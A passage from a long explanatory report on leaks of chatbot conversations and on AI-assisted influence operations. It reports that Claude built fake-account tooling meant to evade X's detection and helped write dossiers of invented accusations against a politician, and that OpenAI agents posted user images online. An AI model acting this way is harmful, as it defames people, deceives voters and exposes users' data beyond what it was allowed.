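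On a shop's website, the tracker might read the page's address and its title, such as "Men's Running Shoes". Chat websites use the same trackers, but their page titles often summarise the user's question. The service writes this summary after the first prompt so that the user can find the chat again in a list. When the user opens another chat, the tracker treats it as a visit to a new page, reads the title and sends it off.

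Bekos and colleagues confirmed this by examining nine of the general chatbots in a modified browser that logged what each program on the page read. All nine leaked the title when the user moved to an existing chat, and six had leaked the title or the prompt earlier, when the user submitted a question. On one service, Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

Exact prompts leaked in other ways. You.com put the prompt into the page's address, so any tracker that read the address received it. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, a Microsoft program called Clarity read the text in the box where the user was typing. Clarity collects much more than the page's title because it records visits for website owners to replay.

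The researchers describe most of this as inadvertent, because the services had installed ordinary tools without considering what a page title contains on a chat website. The services' privacy policies usually mentioned page views and clicks, and several stated that user data was not sold or shared for targeted advertising. But trackers from advertising companies were collecting parts of the chats, which users could not have known from reading the policies.

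### Why the email address matters

A tracker usually recognises a browser by a cookie, a small file containing an identification number. The tracker's owner can use that number to link a question about a dentist on Monday to one about a loan on Tuesday, and an email address can link both questions to a person. Because people use the same address on many websites and devices, a company can also combine the chats with whatever else it knows about them.

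In eight of the general chatbots, one company received both the address and part of the chat. In six of these cases, the researchers could see how to connect the two, because both arrived in the same request or carried the same identifier. For the other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, the company would have had to guess the connection from clues such as the user's IP address. Among the specialised services, AI Lawyer sent the chat's title and the user's email address together to Meta and ByteDance.

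Some services sent a hash of the email address, which is a code calculated from it. A stranger can't easily turn the code back into the address, but a company that already has the address, as Google does for every Gmail user, can calculate the same code and match the two. The companion mode of iAsk sent the address without hashing it. The titles and prompts were always in plain text.

Bekos and colleagues could observe what left the browser but not what happened to it afterwards, so they did not show that any company connected the chats to names or used them to choose advertisements.

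The test conditions probably also affected the totals. The researchers connected from the eastern United States and accepted tracking, so a European who refuses cookies might send trackers much less data. But the researchers searched only for whole titles and prompts, so they would have missed copies that a tracker had shortened or disguised. They also left out paid accounts and mobile apps.

Some of the leaks have since stopped. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected a setting after the researchers contacted it. These quick fixes suggest that the services didn't need this information to work. Users can block trackers with ordinary privacy tools, and services could help by giving chats vaguer titles.

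### Is a title much less than a conversation?

Twelve of the 21 services leaked titles but not exact prompts. Saying that they gave away their users' conversations would be an exaggeration, because a title of a few words contains far less than a conversation. A link also contains less than the prompt around it.

For many sensitive questions, however, people want to hide the subject itself. A hypothetical title such as "Asylum claim after visa expiry", sent with an email address, reveals most of what could hurt the user, even if the details stay private. A year of titles could also show when someone became ill, started looking for another job and consulted a lawyer. The NCSC's 2023 warning about several queries under one login applies to titles too.

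Many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open a document, so a company that opens the links in prompts may see files that the user never pasted into the chat. A cloud key, a short string of characters, can give access to everything a business stores online.

The objection doesn't apply at all to the nine services that sent exact prompts, or to the providers where attackers copied whole requests.

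### Browser extensions and encrypted traffic

Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and spelling checkers, can collect even more than trackers. Many ask for permission to read every page the user visits. On a chat website, such an extension can copy the questions and answers from the screen. Neither encryption nor a provider's promise to delete its own copy prevents this. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious extensions that took conversations from ten AI services, and an audit of nine AI browser extensions, which found that such extensions can send out sensitive page content, including what users type into forms.

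Someone who can't read a chat may still guess its subject. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the sizes of the pieces or the time between them, and answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns. An internet provider, a government that monitors the provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record these patterns without breaking the encryption.

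Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in November 2025 with an attack called Whisper Leak. They trained software to distinguish chats about the legality of money laundering from chats about anything else. For many of the 28 models they tested, it could pick out some of the money-laundering chats without false alarms, even in a simulation where only one chat in 10,000 was on that subject. The software had to be trained on the subject in advance. Someone could train it to find people asking about a banned book or a protest, but it couldn't reconstruct what they wrote.

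OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes before the researchers published. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length, hidden from the user, to each piece of an answer so that the piece's size no longer reveals the length of the words in it. Microsoft tested its own fix and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk to its service.

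## Stored chats that leaked or were handed to courts

Dragos and the Stony Brook researchers mostly found prompts leaking on their way to a model or while a company was handling them. Even chats that don't leak this way are then stored, sometimes for years, and a careless company can expose them or a court can demand them. Users also accidentally publish chats.

### 17.6 million files open to the internet

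In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai that anyone on the internet could open. 302.ai gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The files were stored on Microsoft's cloud service and totaled 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

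Pictures, video and audio took up nearly all of the space. The more than 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1 percent of the files. Each log contained the user's prompts, the answers, the time and the name of the model. Some also contained home addresses, dates of birth and contact details, which users had probably typed in themselves. More than 26,000 compressed archives contained further conversations and their attached files.

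Several logs came from the customer service chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer that Cybernews did not name. Its customers had little way of knowing that 302.ai was keeping their questions.

302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had opened or downloaded the files. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders normally can't see who else has opened a storage folder.

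A similar mistake exposed far more people a few months earlier. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher called Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that also connects people to other companies' models. Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same weakness in 103 of them. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* says the app's maker, Codeway, reportedly fixed all its apps within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026. The quick fix suggests the company could have prevented the exposure with little effort.

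The companies that developed the models did nothing wrong in either case and may have stored their own copies of the chats safely, but the intermediary had a second copy.

### Shared chats in search results

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google search results. Users who created a link to share a chat could also tick a box that made it "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it.

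The magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 of these chats. According to Search Engine Journal, some contained names, CVs, confidential work material and accounts of the user's emotional state. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, describing the option as a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and conceding that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

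Every one of these users had ticked the box, but thousands of people are unlikely to have wanted strangers to read their CVs and confessions. The programmer Simon Willison saw the episode as a lesson in how hard privacy settings are to design (Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*). Someone sending a link to a friend may easily take "discoverable" to mean that the friend can find the chat.

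Shared chats from other chatbots still appeared in search results after the box was removed. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button had no such box. In July 2026, Reddit users found shared Claude chats on Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* puts the number at 200 or more.

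Anthropic replied that it had not given search engines a list of shared chats, and that a link became discoverable only if somebody posted it publicly (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). That is a reasonable defence of the company's design, but anyone who receives a link can post it, so users lose control of the link once they send it to someone else.

### A link that exposed chats nobody had shared

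A flaw in ChatGPT's shared links was more serious because its victims did not have to share anything. Researchers at a company called Parameter found that an attacker could send someone a link to a malicious shared chat. If the recipient opened it while signed in to ChatGPT, the attacker could read that person's private conversations and act in their account. The recipient did not have to do anything else, according to *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026).

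Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October 2026. OpenAI confirmed it three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts. Their tests prove that the attack was possible but can't rule out that somebody else had found the flaw first.

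The damage would have depended on how many chats the victim had kept. Someone who deleted old chats would have had a few weeks of conversation exposed, while someone who never did might have had years exposed.

### Secrets pasted in at work

Employees also put their employers' secrets into chatbots. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to protect the US government's networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only".

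Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, could not use ChatGPT at work, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. The uploads set off automatic security warnings, and officials then assessed whether the uploads had done any harm. CISA said he had permission, controls were in place, and his use was brief and limited.

No public evidence shows that anyone outside OpenAI saw the documents, so this was a loss of control rather than a proven leak. The uploads triggered warnings, but only after the text had left the organization.

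What happens to such a document next depends on the type of account. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI's policies permit this for consumer chats unless the user opts out. The company also disclosed in September 2026 that some of its research agents had posted 53 user-supplied images on outside image-hosting sites (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online*, 2026). OpenAI said it couldn't trace the images to individual users, which protects their privacy but presumably also prevents the company from warning them.

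### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training their AI on its articles, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for ordinary users. The best evidence was in those users' chats, some of which OpenAI was deleting every day.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users chose to delete, even where a privacy law required OpenAI to erase them. Each side in an American civil case must preserve evidence that may be relevant, and the publishers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation afterwards.

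OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The order applied to the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and to most developers who used OpenAI's API. It did not affect customers on the Enterprise plan or anyone with a zero data retention agreement.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, and it stopped on 26 September 2025. The company still had to hold the chats it had already preserved, from April to September, in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 was therefore kept beyond the 30 days stated in the policy.

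### Twenty million conversations

The two sides then disputed which chats the publishers could see. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

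OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The judges did not consider this decisive, because chats containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They also thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected by the removal of names and by a court order restricting who could read the logs. The chats that Meta's contract workers reviewed showed that removing names is the weaker safeguard.

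OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it wrote that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million conversations (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). That is about one in 830,000, but the figure comes from a party to the case and leaves out paraphrases and summaries. The publishers can check this rate only if they also have the conversations in which nothing was copied, which supports the judges' view that the whole sample was relevant. It also means that lawyers obtained millions of strangers' chats, very few of which contained a copied article by OpenAI's count.

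In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding datasets and ChatGPT logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accused the company of deleting chats and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*), and of making the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*).

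In early November both sides were waiting for Stein to rule on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the dispute without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Are chats with a chatbot privileged?

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure to an opponent, and the work-product doctrine protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 two federal courts considered whether these protections extend to chatbot conversations and reached different results.

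In the first case, the criminal prosecution *United States v. Heppner*, a financier charged with fraud had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents found the resulting documents on devices they seized from Bradley Heppner's home, and Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality from a service whose privacy policy allowed it to collect his prompts and disclose them to the authorities. The documents weren't protected work product either, because Heppner had written them without direction from his lawyers. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use Claude.

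In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan employment case, a woman was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the employer wanted records of how she had used ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and held that using it did not amount to showing her work to her opponent.

The decisions conflict less than they appear to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers but worked without their instructions. Oddly, this means someone who can't afford a lawyer may have better protection for their chats than someone who has one. Neither decision binds other courts, so relying on either is risky.

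### How police get hold of chats

Police often don't need the provider's help to get chat transcripts. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in the public court records of a dozen recent legal proceedings, and in many of them investigators had taken the transcripts from the user's own device, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors got Heppner's documents this way. Even if the provider's copy is deleted, investigators may still find one on the user's phone or laptop.

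Police can also request user data from the chatbot company. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it believed was the first US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user by their prompts. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some harmless prompts. Investigators then asked OpenAI who had typed them. The prompts could link the anonymous suspect to a named account, even though they weren't evidence of a crime.

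OpenAI's policy is to give US police the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, but to release other account data in response to a lesser order. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to read emails stored by a provider. A chat looks much like an email exchange, except that the provider's own model writes the replies.

The 2026 rulings weaken that comparison somewhat. Drawing on Stein's decision about the 20 million logs, Rakoff wrote that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily give to an AI company and that the company keeps in the ordinary course of business. Prosecutors can now cite both judges when arguing that police don't need a warrant, although neither judge was deciding that question.

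Few users seem to know any of this. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy tools and so benefits from privacy worries, 75 percent of respondents didn't realise or weren't sure that law enforcement could subpoena their chats.

### The same records catch attackers

Providers keep ordinary users' chats, which courts can demand, in the same kind of store as the prompts that exposed GTG-1002 and the hacktivist. They can't keep only the attackers' chats, because at first they don't know who the attackers are.

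The case for short retention is that nobody can steal, publish or subpoena a chat that no longer exists. Attackers are a tiny share of users, so nearly all stored chats belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Logs also don't cover people who run open-weight models themselves, and they can implicate the wrong person when an attacker uses a stolen API key.

The case for keeping logs is that a provider needs them to connect the separate steps of an attack like GTG-1002's. The provider can also use them to identify the attacker's targets afterwards and warn them. Without stored chats, the publishers could not have tested OpenAI's claims about its product, and anyone else who needed to prove what a chatbot had written would face the same problem.

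A company may not make good use of the chats it stores. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 over chats about gun violence and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided against it. In February 2026 that person carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

How long a provider needs to keep logs is a more important question than whether it should keep any. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and the hacktivist used stolen keys for about a month. Keeping everyone's prompts for thirty days would have covered most of both campaigns, and a provider can keep the few chats it has flagged for longer. These cases are weak evidence for any exact number, because Anthropic caught both attackers. A slower one might have escaped notice if the early logs had already been deleted. But neither case is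 a security reason to keep every user's chats for years.

Most of the exposures described above had little to do with security monitoring. Users kept their chat histories for convenience, 302.ai left its storage open, and the sharing features existed to let people show each other conversations. Providers could reduce all of these risks without making it harder to catch attackers. Privacy and security monitoring conflict over a much smaller set of records, the recent prompts of people who have deleted their chats or asked the provider not to store them.

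### Protections with evidence behind them

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention agreements, which is good evidence for not storing prompts at all. However, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Dragos has now identified MiniMax as a company that exposed users' data even when they had opted out of retention. Consumers usually can't get a zero data retention agreement, but they can delete old chats or use temporary ones. Doing so would have limited what an attacker could read through the flaw in ChatGPT's links, but it did not protect anyone from the court order.

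Using a model directly through its developer avoids leaving a copy of the chats with an intermediary, where they leaked in the cases of both 302.ai and Chat & Ask AI. A flaw at the developer could still expose the chats, as the shared links case shows.

Shared links are easier to deal with. ChatGPT's settings list every link a user has created, and deleting a link stops people from opening the chat through it, but doesn't remove copies they have already made. InternetUA reports that the researchers advise opening links from strangers in a private browser window without signing in. This would have prevented the attack that Parameter found, which required a signed-in account.

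Employers can block public chatbots and provide an approved one, but CISA's experience suggests that exceptions for senior staff undo much of the benefit. An approved tool can also reduce employees' privacy, since the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can let an administrator read their chats.

In 2023 the NCSC advised people to leave sensitive matters out of their prompts, which protects against all these kinds of exposure. It is also the hardest advice to follow, because people often want help with an illness or a legal problem. In DuckDuckGo's survey, one in three users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted.

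## A platform sold to manipulate elections in Malaysia

Stored prompts have also exposed people preparing to sway elections. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned an account whose users had built and run a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics with Claude's help. Anthropic calls the users GTG-84005 and links them to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul.

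The operators disguised the platform as a defensive product for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but in their documents they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Customers could pay for access, a business Anthropic calls "influence as a service". The customer doesn't need writers or programmers and can plausibly deny any involvement.

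Sanders and Schneier predicted in 2023 that a chatbot could do a troll farm's work. GTG-84005 is a good test of that prediction because its platform covered most of that work, from profiling voters to inflating the view counts of politicians' posts.

### What Claude built and what it wrote

Much of what Claude produced for the operators was software. They supplied census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records. They used Claude to build a system that profiled each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.

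This system supplied a version of the precise targeting that Sanders and Schneier had found missing, but Anthropic does not explain how a message written for one constituency would have reached its voters. The profiles may have been more useful for choosing subjects than for delivering messages.

The operators also used Claude Code to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X. The software made each account look like an ordinary user's for a while before deploying it, and included measures to keep X from detecting the network. Dashboard users could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic did not name the customer behind the request, which is not evidence that the prime minister or his staff knew about it.

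Claude's writing was used mainly for a fake news site and a set of dossiers. The site, *Malaysia Pulse*, copied articles from real Malaysian newspapers, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under the names of invented reporters. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without attribution so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting.

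The dossiers imitated intelligence reports and accused an opposition politician and several civil society organisations of wrongdoing. According to Anthropic, the operators made up the allegations. Claude refused some of the requests but helped draft and revise the documents, even though it found nothing to support the accusations when it researched them.

People chose the country, obtained the data, decided whom to attack and looked for customers. They sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Claude therefore seems to have replaced programmers and writers, but not salespeople or anyone who made political decisions. Anthropic did not say how many people worked on the platform, so we can't calculate how much smaller its staff was than a troll farm's.

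### A denial and a stalled inquiry

BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" in a statement on 11 September. According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company was investigating whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without permission. It planned to file a criminal complaint once it had findings.

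Anthropic reports "clear links" to the company but does not explain what they were. It published the network's domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts, which it had not done for GTG-1002. Outsiders can use these details to confirm that the network existed, but probably not to find out who at BBS, if anyone, approved it.

In Malaysia, the youth wing of the MCA party and the Barisan Nasional coalition called the operation a threat to the next general election and asked for a joint investigation and stronger laws, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The communications ministry told parliament on 17 November that the regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic and would then decide what to do. Anthropic did not say when the operation began or how long it lasted, according to a report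 by the news agency AFP carried in Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

Six days later, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic's reply (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). An opposition MP complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November. The inquiry is awkward because the regulator is the body that GTG-84005 had wanted as a customer, and because it depends on a foreign company's records to find out who the platform's customers were.

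### What the Breakout Scale measures

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step rating that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). An investigator finds where an operation first planted its message, then looks for "breakouts", when real people carry the message to a new community, platform or medium. The examples in this table are Nimmo's.

| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
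|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, without leaving the community where it started | A Polish campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Either several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout on any | "Spamouflage", a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose own accounts supplied the reactions |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported it |
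| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the US Democratic Party |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the release of those emails |

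GTG-84005 used X, a website and a YouTube channel with a single video. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up its material on any of them, which put GTG-84005 in Category Two with Spamouflage. The artificial views did not raise the rating, because the scale is designed to exclude totals that an operator can inflate. One of the platform's dashboards showed figures in the millions for a senior government official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. The platform may have misled its customers too, since a seller of influence has a reason to show them large numbers.

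Nimmo measured spread because he thought investigators could not measure changes of opinion during an operation. They would have to poll the audience before, during and after it, and then separate its effect from that of everything else people had heard. Investigators also often don't know what the operators wanted. For example, in May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo initially considered this a success for the Russians, but later decided he couldn't tell whether it was.

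*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the scale works less well for operations that don't seek wide exposure. The Malaysian dossiers are a plausible example, since a false accusation could do serious harm by convincing one newspaper editor or police officer. Another operation in Anthropic's report, which the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony for two people to deliver to a tiny but important audience at the UN Human Rights Council.

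Companies also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because videos matching its output had appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, that is closer to Category Two. A difference of one category between two operations is therefore not very meaningful, though a difference of two or three probably is.

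### 8,913 articles and few readers

A commercial network run from France published far more than GTG-84005 and reached the same category. Anthropic calls the network GTG-54002 and traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. In about ten weeks in mid-2025, the operators registered domains for some 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Each site had its own X account. More than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles.

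Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real news reports. The operators' software sent prompts that specified the same format and length for every article, so it could publish them automatically. It sometimes had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. According to Anthropic, which could not identify the customers, the network's politics changed depending on who was paying.

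The network published at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages. Its main audiences were in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. This helped reveal that a single operator controlled the sites.

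Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts claimed ties to Congo, and the network's Congolese news page became its most popular account, though much of that popularity was presumably fake.

Anthropic describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, but only 318 articles, less than 4 percent of the total, were about it. The others may have been there mainly to make the sites look like working newspapers. If so, the total shows how easily Claude could produce filler and is a poor measure of how much political persuasion the customers bought.

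### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic gave the highest rating in its report, Category Four, to GTG-04001, a Russian-directed operation in the Central African Republic that already had a radio station. The operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied daily material to the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. The research project All Eyes on Wagner found that Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, had created and funded the station in 2017.

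The operator gave Claude the subject and the political message, usually in favour of Russia and the local government and against France. Claude turned these into scripts and posts that appeared to come from Central African journalists. The station broadcast the material, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated it. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

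The operation still employed staff, and the operator used Claude for some management work as well as writing. Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also helped to score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss.

The rating fairly describes how far the material travelled, but reading it as a measure of success would overstate Claude's contribution. Nimmo's fourth category was meant for messages that start on social media and then reach the mainstream press. GTG-04001 had a broadcaster from the start, so it would have had listeners whoever wrote the scripts. Anthropic published no audience figures.

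Even operators who own an outlet may not reach a large audience with every item. Anthropic also banned four accounts that prepared material for Russian state media. One post that closely matched Claude's text got about 2,000 views on a Telegram channel connected with Sputnik Moldova, while other text aired on Russian television or radio. Anthropic did not rate this group of accounts.

### Fake Americans and a fake institute

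OpenAI has found similar differences among ChatGPT users. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group posed as Americans and complained on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks this group's operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group posted comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy.

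OpenAI put this activity in Category One because most of the posts drew little or no response and none spread beyond X. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. But it acknowledged that the campaign was exploiting concerns Americans already had, and the Category One rating does not suggest that it was trying to exaggerate the threat.

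A Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in August did slightly better. It promoted the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. Its website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

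OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT for social media posts that promoted the institute. ChatGPT wrote none of the articles on the site. The operators also had it write German posts for a Telegram channel called *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck") and make logos for a dozen such channels. Typical posts about the institute got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

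The institute seemed credible mostly because it used copied scholarship and real experts' names, which doesn't require AI. But OpenAI found the rest of the campaign by starting with the AI-written posts.

### Fake videos before the US midterms

The best-documented covert operation before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 relied on video and on accounts that already had followers. It was run by a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516. In the week of 19 October, the group spread two videos that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reconstructs how the videos spread.

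A month-old account with few followers posted the videos on X. Fifteen accounts immediately shared the post. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, identified them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea, a threat intelligence company, counted about 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. X suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two removed their posts.

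The research company Graphika thought the operators had probably used AI to make the videos. Linvill said Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to replace their faces. A chatbot may have helped with the script, but nobody has reported evidence of that. The influencers appear to have mattered more than the bots. The three large accounts had already spread other stories attributed to the group, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. On Nimmo's scale, prominent people can raise an operation to Category Five only if they are independent of it, so a rating would depend on whether Russia had paid these accounts.

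Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told reporters about Russian disinformation and more narrowly targeted Chinese efforts, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Himes told NPR there was no sign of foreign countries interfering with the voting itself.

Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, and that US officials feared they would do the same before the midterms. In mid-October it was not clear whether they were doing so.

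### Why most of the operations lacked an audience

Anthropic found that most of the material in its cases drew little or no real engagement. It attributes this partly to early detection, since it can see operators planning and writing before any posts appear on a social network. If that is right, the low ratings suggest that bans work and that some operations would have grown without them. The alternative explanation is that chatbots make it easier to produce content but not to interest people in it.

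Early detection could well explain the low rating in the Malaysian case. The operators registered the domain for *Malaysia Pulse* on 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August, so the site had less than four months to attract readers. The general election had not yet happened, and the operators may have been saving some of their accounts for it. A low early rating is also a poor predictor of later influence. Nimmo judged that the Internet Research Agency's operation had spread little in September 2014 but had influenced policy by late 2016.

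The explanation fits the French network less well. Anthropic says it stopped this operation "early", but the sites and most of the fake accounts dated from mid-2025, and the bans in the report began in December. The operators therefore probably had at least four months and published almost 9,000 articles without finding much of an audience. The Burke Institute's operators registered its website in February 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's report. Anthropic began investigating the Central African operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, when the operation already had listeners.

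Older operations provide stronger evidence that getting attention is the main obstacle. No AI company could have stopped the Polish campaign of 2017 or Spamouflage while their operators were drafting posts. Both published in bulk, and real people mostly ignored them. Operators could already produce more text than people would read before they had ChatGPT, so making text easier to produce did not solve their main problem. The operations that did reach people used a radio station, Telegram channels with followers or influencers.

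Lack of an audience is therefore the better general explanation, but only for detected operations. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such work emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which providers can't monitor. Outside investigators may also be missing more operations than they used to. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US government's cooperation with states and industry was weakening before the midterms.

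There is very little independent evidence about the effect on voters. Alethea's count of 857,000 views is the best outside figure for any of these audiences, but a view could come from a bot, a person who didn't believe the video or someone who already disliked the candidate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured opinions. Persuasion experiments do, but they study conversations between a chatbot and a voter, and these operations didn't work that way. Linvill doubted that the videos would convert anyone, because "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but he thought they could reinforce existing beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, suggested that false stories late in a campaign are meant to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid.

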